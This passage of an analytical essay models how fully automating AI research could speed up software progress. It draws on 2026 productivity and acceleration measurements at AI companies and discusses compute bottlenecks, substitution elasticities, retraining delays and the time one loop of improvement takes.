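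### Code written and work done in 2026

By 2026, companies were reporting the effects of automation, with the most striking figures about code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding 8 times as much code per day as in 2024.

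The amount of code written is a poor measure of f. Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Some of the extra code is also for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of error, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Without AI, Anthropic would be unlikely to have spent that much of an engineer's time on these errors, so the fixes were presumably worth less than four years of work. More code also takes more checking, and human review has become a new bottleneck at the company.

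Still, Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what individual Anthropic researchers achieve. In a simple version of the argument, coding is half of a researcher's work, the other half goes no faster, and the two halves combine as labour and compute do in Davidson and Houlden's equation. Research output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8. If half of the lines were padding, useful code would have risen only fourfold and output would have doubled.

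Employees' own estimates are in a similar range. When Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

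Developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be wrong. In METR's experiment of early 2025, software developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) later criticised a survey of model use in Anthropic's February risk report for relying on such estimates, and for its small sample and the framing of its questions. A new experiment would avoid relying on these estimates, but it has become hard to run. METR (2026) reported in February that its latest attempt gave unreliable results, because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI. Those who refuse are probably the ones AI helps most, so the experiment understates the benefit. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

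Even a perfect measure of output per researcher would only estimate labour, the present-day counterpart of J. A fourfold increase is very small compared with 900, and the need for compute further reduces its effect on progress.

### Tasks that AI completes on its own

Counts of completed tasks help show how close full automation is. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), cited by Chan and colleagues, reports that the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

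OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the company's agents independently completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied widely by type of task. As Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

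These percentages are a poor measure of the speed of research, because the work that AI can't do still takes as long as before. If AI did 26% of the work without taking any human time, the same staff could get through only about 1.35 times as much of the same mix of work. Full automation removes this limit, so f could be far larger than any gain that companies see before full automation.

The work that remains is also the hardest to hand over to AI. In one Anthropic study, models suggested a next step at 129 points where a researcher had made a poor choice. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the work had turned out, judged that by April 2026 the best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 points where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

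A November 2026 test described in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, not even the two that score highest on its index of AI capabilities.

In one strong counterexample, Anthropic's agents took on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and designed all the experiments themselves. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, compared with 23% for two human researchers working for about a week. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. So at the end of 2026, AI was doing a great deal of research work but could not replace the people who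 direct it.

### How fast progress has actually become

Of the quantities measured in 2026, only the speed of progress is the same kind of quantity as f. The best evidence on it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main findings.

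This conclusion draws on an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR guesses that about 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

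Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In a public report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in a private version of the report and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as showing that the company has already crossed that threshold.

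Comparing METR's figure with f requires separating software from compute. If each used to contribute half of progress and compute has kept growing as before, software must improve three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Counting only the part of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI reduces this to about 2.6 times. With the same two adjustments, METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 becomes roughly 1.5 to 4.2.

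AI may already have sped up software progress at Anthropic by more than Davidson and Houlden's lower bound for full automation, even though people still do much of the research. An f of 2 or 3 therefore looks too low, unless the remaining steps to full automation add almost nothing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. The speed-up at Anthropic doesn't test the upper end of the range, because a doubling under partial automation is compatible with an f of 5 or of 30.

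The comparison also depends on which earlier period is used as the baseline. Davidson and Houlden measure f against progress from 2020 to 2024, while METR's baseline starts in March 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Progress in 2026 would look even faster if measured against the slower years before that. But the 2024 acceleration came with a new way of training models, well before AI did much of the research. A similar change could explain more of the latest acceleration than METR supposes.

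### From faster researchers to faster progress

The 2026 figures also allow a rough check on the exponent α, since they include both how much faster researchers work and how much faster models improve. Estimates of how the two are related vary widely. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, guesses that overall AI progress would double if every researcher worked about 5 times as fast. Redwood puts the corresponding figure in the AI Futures Project's model at around 8. Anthropic thought a doubling would require productivity gains about ten times as large as those it had observed. Redwood interprets this as about a 40-fold gain, which it considers far too high.

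METR's assessment is evidence against Anthropic's figure. In March, the median respondent in Anthropic's poll claimed a fourfold productivity gain. If AI caused most of a doubling in the pace of progress by October, either researchers became about ten times more productive still in those seven months, or the productivity gain required for that speed-up is much lower than Anthropic thought. The second explanation is much more likely.

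If a doubling of overall progress again means a tripling of software progress, Redwood's guess implies an α of 0.68, the AI Futures Project's model 0.53 and Anthropic's estimate 0.30. With λ still at 0.6, 30 copies of each researcher at 30 times human speed would then give initial speed-ups of about 41, 18 and 5. The conversions from Redwood and the AI Futures Project fit METR's findings better, and both give results well above Davidson and Houlden's median of 8. However, those conversions describe researchers who work 5 or 8 times as fast, with the same number of people sharing the chips. With 900 times the labour competing for the same compute, each further increase in speed would probably help less, and the initial speed-up would fall short of these figures.

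## How scarce compute for experiments caps the speed-up

AI researchers usually have to test an idea for a better training method to learn whether it works. Tests take compute, which a jump in research labour doesn't add. Tom Davidson describes the resulting objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), then argues against it. The objection is that abundant researchers could plan experiments better and waste less compute, but only up to a point. After that, the number of experiments they could run would limit progress, which would slow because later improvements take more experiments to find.

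The base case already allows for scarce compute by giving labour only half the weight in research. But it also assumes that extra labour can keep substituting for compute indefinitely. In this model, doubling the workforce with the same chips speeds up progress by 23%, whether the company goes from 1,000 researchers to 2,000 or from one million to two million.

### How easily labour can replace compute

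Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. For a taxi firm, the elasticity between drivers and cars is very low, because once every car is on the road day and night, extra drivers are useless however low their wages. For a builder who can dig a trench with either one mechanical digger or many spades, the elasticity between diggers and spades is high.

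If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is above 1, enough of one input can almost replace the other. Below 1, the scarce input limits output, however much of the other is added. At exactly 1, extra labour always helps, though each additional person helps less. Davidson and Houlden assume a value of 1, which the base case adopts.

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025) explains why a limit can be so severe by describing research as a set of tasks whose results combine as some kind of average. If that average is a harmonic mean, it depends mostly on the smallest numbers, so one enormous number can't pull it up the way it would an ordinary average. If two inputs both start at 1 and one grows without limit, their harmonic mean never rises above 2. The speed of a computer program depends on the speed of its parts in this way, and an earlier study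 that Jones co-wrote, covering hundreds of scientific and technical fields, found that the median field is close to a harmonic mean too. However, that study compared teams of people, so applying it to machines is a stretch.

Jones also expects the effect to vary by field. A superhuman AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the tasks are thinking, but it might add little in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are much of the work. AI research is hard to place on this scale because it is partly software design and partly an experimental science.

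The same kind of averaging gives a formula for the initial speed-up when compute stays fixed:

speed-up = [½J^ρ + ½]^(λ/ρ)

Economists call this form CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution". The term with J represents labour, which has grown J-fold, and the other ½ represents compute, which has not grown. The equal weights of ½ mean that, before the jump, 1% more labour would have helped as much as 1% more compute. The exponent ρ (rho) equals 1 − 1/σ, so it is zero when σ is 1 and negative when σ is below 1. As ρ approaches zero, the formula approaches J^(λ/2), or J^0.3, which is the base case.

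When ρ is negative, J^ρ gets smaller as the workforce grows. If ρ is −0.2, J^ρ falls to a quarter when the workforce grows 1,024-fold and to about a sixteenth when it grows a millionfold. The bracket therefore shrinks towards ½, and the speed-up approaches a ceiling of 2^(−λ/ρ), however large the workforce becomes. With λ at 0.6, the ceiling is 8 if ρ is −0.2 and about 2.3 if ρ is −0.5.

Forethought gives higher ceilings, 32 and 4, for the same values of ρ because it leaves out λ, the discount for stepping on toes. Its figures are right if the discount applies only to researchers' labour. The lower ceilings follow from Davidson and Houlden's growth equation, which applies the discount to labour and compute together.

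The ceilings of 8 and 2.3 also depend on compute having half the weight before the jump. If it had two-thirds, they would fall to 3.4 and 1.6.

### What a ceiling does to the total

Once progress is close to the ceiling, the extra labour that better software provides has almost no effect, so the feedback loop stops working. Nothing then offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements, so the pace falls faster than in the base case. The old pace returns when S^β has grown as large as the ceiling, so the whole speed-up can add at most

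log₁₀(ceiling)/β

With β at 0.5, as in the base case, that is about 1.8 orders of magnitude of S if ρ is −0.2 and 0.7 if ρ is −0.5, compared with a total of 4.5 without a ceiling.

These limits apply to a labour jump of any size, and a real jump would fall somewhat short of them. The table shows the gains from a 1,024-fold jump, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5. These results come from putting the CES formula into the growth equation and do not appear in any published simulation. Gains are in OOMs of S, with OOMs of training efficiency in brackets.

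| ρ | σ | Ceiling on the speed-up | Initial speed-up | Gain before the old pace returns | Most that any labour jump could bring | Time until the old pace returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base case) | 1 | None | 8 | 4.5 (2.3) | No limit | 19 months |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 64 | 5.6 | 2.3 (1.1) | 3.6 (1.8) | 10 months |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 8 | 4.1 | 1.5 (0.7) | 1.8 (0.9) | 8 months |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.9 (0.4) | 0.9 (0.5) | 6 months |
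| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 0.7 (0.4) | 0.7 (0.4) | 5 months |

Even a weak bottleneck (ρ = −0.1) halves the total gain relative to the base case, although its ceiling of 64 is far above the initial speed-up. This is because extra labour starts to add less to progress long before the speed-up nears the ceiling. After a 1,024-fold jump in the workforce, doubling it again would speed up progress by 15% if ρ is −0.1 and by 8% if ρ is −0.2, compared with 23% in the base case.

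The lead over the old trend shrinks even more, from a peak of 2.2 years in the base case to seven months if ρ is −0.2 and about two months if ρ is −0.5. At ρ = −0.5, the first year after full automation would bring hardly more software progress than a year at the old pace, though the progress would come earlier in the year.

A bottleneck can also turn runaway acceleration into a temporary speed-up. With Davidson and Houlden's central value for β, 0.25, progress accelerates if ρ is zero. If ρ is −0.2, progress starts to slow once labour has grown more than about fivefold, so after a thousandfold jump in labour it would slow from the first day. S could then grow by at most 3.6 orders of magnitude.

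Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett predicted a limit of this kind in 2025, when they wrote that a software explosion would "fizzle out after less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency". Their Epoch AI essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, uses an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital (σ) of 0.7, taken from a study of US manufacturing. The essay does not show how the prediction follows from that figure, and Davidson writes that he isn't sure where the claim comes from. The formula gives a similar limit. With σ at 0.7, the limit is about 0.8 OOMs of S if β is 0.5, and 1.7 OOMs of S if β is 0.25, which is still less than one OOM of training efficiency.

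Besides manufacturing, Epoch AI's essay cites evidence from AI, where software efficiency and the compute used for experiments have both been growing three- to fourfold a year, faster than in any other area of software it considers. The essay treats this as a sign that experiments matter, but acknowledges that it can't show how far researchers could replace experiments. It also points out that programming libraries, coding assistants and laboratory machines have already automated large parts of research without a dramatic acceleration. This last argument is much weaker now, given the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. The essay describes all of this evidence as low in quality and does not rule out an elasticity of 1 or more in AI research.

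### What AI companies' spending shows

A washing-machine factory may be a poor model for an AI company, so it would be better to estimate σ from data on AI companies. Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using figures on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Not all the companies existed for the whole period, so they had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

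The method relies on the definition of σ. Over the decade, wages rose steeply relative to the price of compute. If σ were 1, a 10% rise in that ratio would lead a company to use about 10% more compute per employee, leaving the share of its spending that goes to each unchanged. A larger increase in compute per employee would mean that compute and labour are good substitutes, while a smaller one would mean that neither can easily replace the other.

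Whitfill and Wu estimate that σ is 2.58, far above 1, so the companies responded strongly to changes in price. As compute got cheaper, they spent a larger share of their money on it. Firms don't do this when more of one input is of little use without more of the other.

But researchers may need experiments of a certain size rather than raw compute. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore count how many experiments the size of a company's biggest training runs its research compute could support. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. This reverses the meaning of the shift in spending. The companies were spending a growing share of their money on something that was getting more expensive, presumably because they could not do without it. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is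 impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

The two estimates imply very different speed-ups. With σ at 2.58 and the other values unchanged, a 1,024-fold labour jump would make software progress 33 times as fast. Returns would also rise to about 1.2, so the speed-up in the base case would no longer fade. With σ at zero, the ceiling is 1, so there is no speed-up. Whitfill and Wu say that when σ is below 1, an intelligence explosion is possible only if improvements get easier to find as software advances. They consider this implausible, since human researchers could then have set one off by themselves.

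The data are too weak to show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, the ratio that The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, on which the less favourable estimate depends, and they warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. The favourable estimate is also insecure, because it drops from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculate compute prices differently. At 0.89, the bottleneck would still be mild, with a ceiling of about 32 and a limit of 3 OOMs of S.

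How much scarce compute limits the speed-up depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If researchers can trust tests on models trained with a thousandth of the compute, they can run a thousand tests with the compute of one full-size run, and the shortage matters far less. If they can only trust tests close to full size, a developer with a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of tests. Better algorithms would not raise that number, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier runs in the same proportion. The developer would use the savings to train a more capable model, and the next experiments would have to match it.

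Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on whether small experiments can replace large ones as mixed. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and more research might improve those predictions. But the full benefit of some improvements appears only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when compute is plentiful but fairly small ones when it is scarce, so a small test would have shown only part of its benefit. In July 2026, Whitfill, who had since joined METR, and Tom Cunningham wrote that a shortage of experiments might make an acceleration fizzle out, but that the evidence for this was not overwhelming.

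### Ways around the shortage

Davidson's case against the objection starts with the estimates from other industries. Forethought reports that these put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15. With λ at 0.6, that range implies ceilings on the speed-up between 1.4 and 16. Such estimates are hard to get right, and they usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, which is too narrow a range to reveal much about ρ. Doubling the workforce speeds up progress by 23% if ρ is zero and by 21% if it is −0.5, a difference too small to detect in most data. With a 1,024-fold increase, the same two values give speed-ups of 8 and 2.2. This is a good reason to distrust the manufacturing figure, but it only makes the ceiling less certain, not higher.

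Another reply is that bottlenecks weaken with time. Economists who study longer periods find values of ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Human firms need years or decades for this, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise AI research in days or weeks. That guess matters because at ρ = −0.2 the speed-up lasts only eight months. A reorganisation that took a year would come too late to prolong it, though it could start a new one.

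The published estimates also describe what happens when a firm hires more workers, whereas automated researchers might be faster and smarter as well. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was a factor of six. A sixfold gain is impossible without more compute if ρ is below about −0.23, or −0.39 if λ is left out. Eight people's guesses are weak evidence, but they conflict with most of the economic estimates.

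Probably the most important reply is that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. An algorithm that is twice as efficient lets researchers run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, so the input that the argument treats as fixed grows. In the formula, this raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it. If researchers learned to get the same information from a tenth of the compute, the ceiling would rise about fourfold, and the limit on the total would rise by 1.2 OOMs of S, which at ρ = −0.5 means from 0.7 to 1.9.

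If the compute needed per experiment kept falling as fast as training efficiency improved, the limit would be 1.8 OOMs of S at ρ = −0.5 and 4.5 at ρ = −0.2, as much as the base case gives. But this calculation may count some of the benefit twice, because past software progress also reduced the compute experiments needed, and existing estimates of how quickly improvements get harder to find may already include this effect.

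A sceptic could argue that only experiments near the size of frontier training runs matter, and that their number does not grow. Davidson replies that, if so, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms did not improve more slowly. This is evidence against Whitfill and Wu's estimate of zero elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which implies that hiring more researchers would have achieved nothing. It is much weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck. If labour had grown tenfold while the number of such experiments stayed the same, research effort would have become 2.0 times as productive at ρ = 0 and 1.7 times at ρ = −0.4. Nobody has measured past progress precisely enough to distinguish the two.

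Some improvements need few large experiments. For example, developers can build better tools around a finished model or use its own output as training data. Davidson argues that the CES formula treats research as limited by its weakest part, whereas a developer needs only one good way to improve its software and can choose whichever depends least on compute. This would bring ρ close to zero for as long as that method kept yielding gains. Some kinds of software improvement run out after a doubling or two.

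Davidson gives considerable weight to how low the implied ceilings are. He finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers could speed up software progress by less than 10 times at most, and doubtful that their maximum would be less than 30 times. In his version of the formula, these judgements require ρ to be above −0.3 and −0.2 respectively, or above −0.18 and −0.12 with λ included. But a sceptic who thinks the maximum is low has no reason to accept these judgements, which rest on the same kind of informed guessing as the surveys about the initial speed-up.

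Events at Anthropic provide a better test. The 2.6-fold speed-up in software that METR's findings imply already exceeds the ceiling of 2.3 for ρ = −0.5 and is close to the ceiling of 2.8 for ρ = −0.4. Either AI research has a weaker bottleneck than manufacturing, or the true speed-up was smaller, which is possible because METR's range extends down to the equivalent of about 1.5. The ceilings would also be higher without λ, at 4 and 5.7.

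Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He also gives a 10–40% chance that software alone will bring at least 5 OOMs of training efficiency within a year despite the bottleneck. That equals 10 OOMs of S, more than twice the total in the base case, so his forecast is about a runaway. He says the exact value of ρ within his range matters little until labour has grown by about 5 OOMs. But it matters sooner for a temporary speed-up, which makes most of its gains early. After a thousandfold jump in labour, even his own version of the formula gives a speed-up of about 10 at ρ = −0.2 and 32 at ρ = 0. With λ included and β at 0.5, moving from ρ = 0 to ρ = −0.2 cuts the first year's gain from 3.7 to 1.8 OOMs of S, or from three years of normal software progress to a year and a half.

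## Why the speed-up may arrive gradually: partial automation, training time and limits to parallel work

The growth law assumes that better software immediately produces better AI researchers, but much of it can't do so until a new model is trained. Chan and colleagues note that training a frontier model can take three months or more. In the base case, software improves eight times as fast just after full automation, doubling every 11 days. During a three-month training run, it would double more than five times, and the pace of improvement would fall by half.

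Better prompts, better tools and cheaper ways to run a model can improve a finished model within days. But a new network design or a new way of training from scratch helps the AI workforce only after someone has trained a model with it. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much such slow steps would hold back progress.

The base case also assumes that AI takes over all the research overnight, from people who had no AI help before. That assumption is already wrong at Anthropic, where METR's findings imply that AI had sped up software progress about 2.6-fold by October 2026.

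### Earlier systems take the easy gains

Davidson and Houlden see this as a flaw in their main simulations. If full automation would make software progress 30 times as fast, they write, the AI systems just before that point may already have made it 10 times as fast and used up the easiest improvements. Software would then be closer to its effective limits and returns (r) would be lower, so the remaining speed-up would be smaller than in the simulations.

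The growth law can be used to calculate how a slower arrival affects a temporary speed-up. The results below assume that the boost from automation rises by the same percentage every month until it reaches eightfold, with the other base-case inputs unchanged. They follow from the published equation but do not appear in any published simulation. Progress is measured in years of normal software progress, and time is measured from the start of the takeover.

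| Time AI takes to take over the research | Fastest pace, compared with the old pace | Most progress in any 12 months | Time until the old pace returns | Largest lead over the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight | 8 times | 3.1 years | 19 months | 2.2 years |
| 6 months | 4.1 times | 2.6 years | 22 months | 1.9 years |
| 1 year | 2.8 times | 2.2 years | 26 months | 1.6 years |
| 2 years | 1.7 times | 1.6 years | 33 months | 1.0 years |

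In every row, software gains the same 15 doublings, or 4.5 OOMs of software level S (2.3 of training efficiency), before the old pace returns. The old pace returns once the growing difficulty of finding improvements cancels the whole boost, which takes the same amount of progress however the boost arrived. A slow takeover does change when the progress comes, so measuring only from full automation would miss much of it. Half of the 15 doublings come before full automation if the takeover lasts a year, and three-quarters do if it lasts two years.

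If the takeover lasted 3.75 years, software would never improve faster than it used to, because automation would only make up for the staff and chips that developers had stopped adding.

The takeover may well last a couple of years. Since 2024, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months. Chan and colleagues calculate that if this continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to do research projects that take several months. The speed-up at Anthropic is already larger than the table shows for a takeover that slow. However, the company kept adding chips and staff, which the table leaves out, and returns may also be higher than the base case's 0.6.

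In the gradual variant of Davidson and Houlden's model, automation first adds 10% to the pace of software progress. The boost then grows linearly for five years, roughly as long as they expect compute for AI development to keep growing quickly, until it reaches a final value between 2 and 32. The chance that at least ten years of overall AI progress fit into one year is 32%, compared with 17% in the main model. The chance of fitting at least three years into one is only slightly higher than in the main model, at 59% compared with 56%.

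It would be odd if a slower start made extreme outcomes more likely, and Davidson and Houlden suspect that their inputs explain the result. They had lowered their median for r from 1.7 to 1.2 because earlier systems would use up the easy gains. The gradual variant simulates those earlier years directly, so they restored the median to 1.7 and raised the range from 0.4–3.6 to 0.57–5.1. They also moved the effective limits on training efficiency 3 OOMs further away, from 6–16 OOMs to 9–19, because the simulation starts with less advanced software.

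Each change makes sense, but together they overcompensate, giving the gradual variant better returns than the main model at the same stage of progress. In the model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. At the median values, r in the gradual variant would still be about 1.34 after software had covered the extra 3 orders of magnitude, while the main model starts from 1.2 at the same distance from the limits.

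Below the threshold, the growth law can separate the effect of gradual arrival from that of a higher r. With r at 0.6 and a five-year rise to an eightfold boost, software progress would peak at about 1.3 times its old pace. Raising r to 0.85, the same proportional increase that Davidson and Houlden made, lifts that peak to 2.2 times. Gradual arrival therefore makes the speed-up much milder, and the higher r offsets part of that. Davidson and Houlden report no run that keeps the original inputs, so the rise from 17% to 32% is poor evidence that a gradual takeover is more explosive.

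### Training runs that shrink and stretch

Training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI finds that the time developers spend training frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worth the wait. A longer run uses more compute, but it also starts earlier, with older algorithms and chips. If algorithms and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length d that ends on a given date produces a model whose effective compute is proportional to

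d × e^(−gd)

The best length for a training run is 1/g, where g is the combined continuous growth rate of algorithms and chips. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, the rates Epoch AI uses, the best length is 8.6 months, which matches Epoch's estimate. If algorithms improved eight times as fast, it would fall to about 40 days. Developers would therefore have good reason to shorten their runs at the start of a speed-up and lengthen them again as it faded.

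Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, works out how training time affects the feedback loop. Each round of progress has two steps, improving the software and training a new model with it, and a round takes half as long only if both steps do. When training efficiency doubles, a developer can halve the training time by training an equally good model with half the compute, instead of a better model with the same compute. In Davidson's central case of accelerating progress, software has to double about five times for the pace to double. With retraining, it has to double about six times, because one doubling goes into shortening the training run. This assumes that developers can spread training over enough chips to shorten it. If they can't, retraining could slow progress far more.

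Davidson and Houlden turn this argument into a second variant of their simulation, which replaces the slowdown exponent δ with

δ / (1 + |δ|)

Retraining makes the speed-up fade more slowly. As progress slows, developers can use longer training runs, and a run twice as long on the same chips adds about as much as a doubling of training efficiency. This lowers a δ of 0.2 to 0.17, so the pace halves after six doublings of software instead of five.

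The paper mistakenly describes accelerating progress as the case where δ is positive, when a positive δ means that progress slows. The final formula is still correct in both cases because it uses an absolute value.

With δ at 0.17, the base case would gain 5.4 orders of magnitude of S instead of 4.5 before the old pace returned (2.7 of the 5.4 from training efficiency), and the speed-up would last 23 months instead of 19. In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, which mix accelerating and fading cases, the same change makes almost no difference, raising the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 17% to 19%.

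But the variant changes only how the pace develops after the start. Davidson and Houlden leave the initial speed-up unchanged because, they say, their estimate of it already accounts for training time. The extra order of magnitude or so of software progress therefore depends on the assumption in doubt, that software can double every 11 days while new models take three months to train.

Forethought's research note models a sudden start, in which a developer has just spent 100 days training its first AI system able to do all the research. In one version, every better algorithm immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. In the other, the developer splits its compute equally between finding better algorithms and continually retraining the AI researchers, which improve only as the retraining proceeds. After 60 days, the researchers in the second version are only about 1.6 times as productive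 as at the start, because two months of retraining add little to a model that has already had 100 days of training.

Davidson's cases are all runaways, and he measures how long each takes to reach infinite capability in the model. Retraining makes this take 3 to 3.5 times as long if the first run lasted 100 days, and 2 to 2.5 times as long if it lasted 30 days. Those delays are far bigger than the step from five doublings to six would suggest. Davidson attributes the difference to the five-to-six calculation's assumption that developers have been shortening their runs as progress sped up. If AI took over research suddenly, developers would still be in the middle of long runs, without the time to adjust that a gradual takeover would give them.

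The note leaves out improvements that need no retraining, which Davidson thinks could still allow very fast progress. The delays it estimates are therefore probably too long, though nobody has measured what share of software progress developers could achieve without training a new model.

### How long one trip around the loop takes

Ord borrows the term "generation time" from the study of populations and epidemics to describe how long it takes to go once around the feedback loop. In his example, a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the feedback gets louder in steps of that length. In AI research the steps could last months, and models that treat the feedback as continuous, as the growth law does, leave them out.

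Generation time, the time one trip around the loop takes, is different from doubling time. A loop that doubles its input every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds, but the first can compound its gains twice as often. Ord proves that if generation time can't fall below some minimum, progress can't become infinitely fast in finite time, however much each trip adds. If each trip multiplies capability by the same factor, growth eventually becomes exponential, though perhaps very fast.

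AI research contains improvement loops of very different lengths. Designing the successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and improving the way developers train models from scratch takes months. An agent can take just seconds to rewrite its own tools and instructions. Ord expects the very short loops to run out of improvements quickly, because they leave the model itself unchanged.

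Ord studies explosive growth and does not apply this analysis to a speed-up that fades, but the growth law makes it easy to do so. If improvements take three months to reach the AI workforce, the larger workforce starts work on the first day but gets no better for three months. During that time, software improves by 3.8 doublings instead of 5.4, as it would without any feedback. These figures count methods the developer has found, even if no finished model uses them yet. In later months, progress depends on a workforce that is always three months out of date.

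| Delay before better software improves the workforce | Years of normal software progress in the first year |
|---|---|
| None (base case) | 3.1 |
| 3 months | 2.4 |
| 6 months | 2.1 |
| No feedback at all | 1.8 |

A three-month delay also lowers the total gain made before the old pace returns, from 4.5 to 4.0 OOMs of S (from 2.3 to 2.0 of training efficiency), and cuts the largest lead over the old trend from 2.2 to 1.6 years. With a six-month delay, the pace falls to 1.2 times the old one just before the first improvements reach the workforce, then picks up again.

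These losses are modest because most of the first year's progress comes from the labour jump itself, which needs no second generation of models. A runaway's acceleration comes entirely from feedback, so a long delay slows it much more. In Burtsev's model, once research is fast enough, speeding it up further hardly makes a runaway grow faster, because the delay limits its growth. Below the threshold, feedback still helps despite the delay. In one of his scenarios, which has a half-year delay and never becomes self-amplifying, feedback cuts the time to reach the level he labels artificial general intelligence from 24 years to 21, and the level he labels superintelligence from 96 years to 74. He chose the strength of the feedback for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts.

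The delay matters to people outside the company because they see finished models, and the first model trained entirely with methods found after full automation could not appear until at least one training run later. In the base case, software would already have doubled more than five times by then. Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for training from scratch and for the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers.

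### How many researchers can usefully work at once

The previous calculations assume the whole enlarged workforce has something useful to do. Trammell doubts this can hold for arbitrarily large workforces. A company that doubles all its inputs can make twice as many goods, but a second copy of the same idea is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks, have people or machines do them at the same time, and combine the results.

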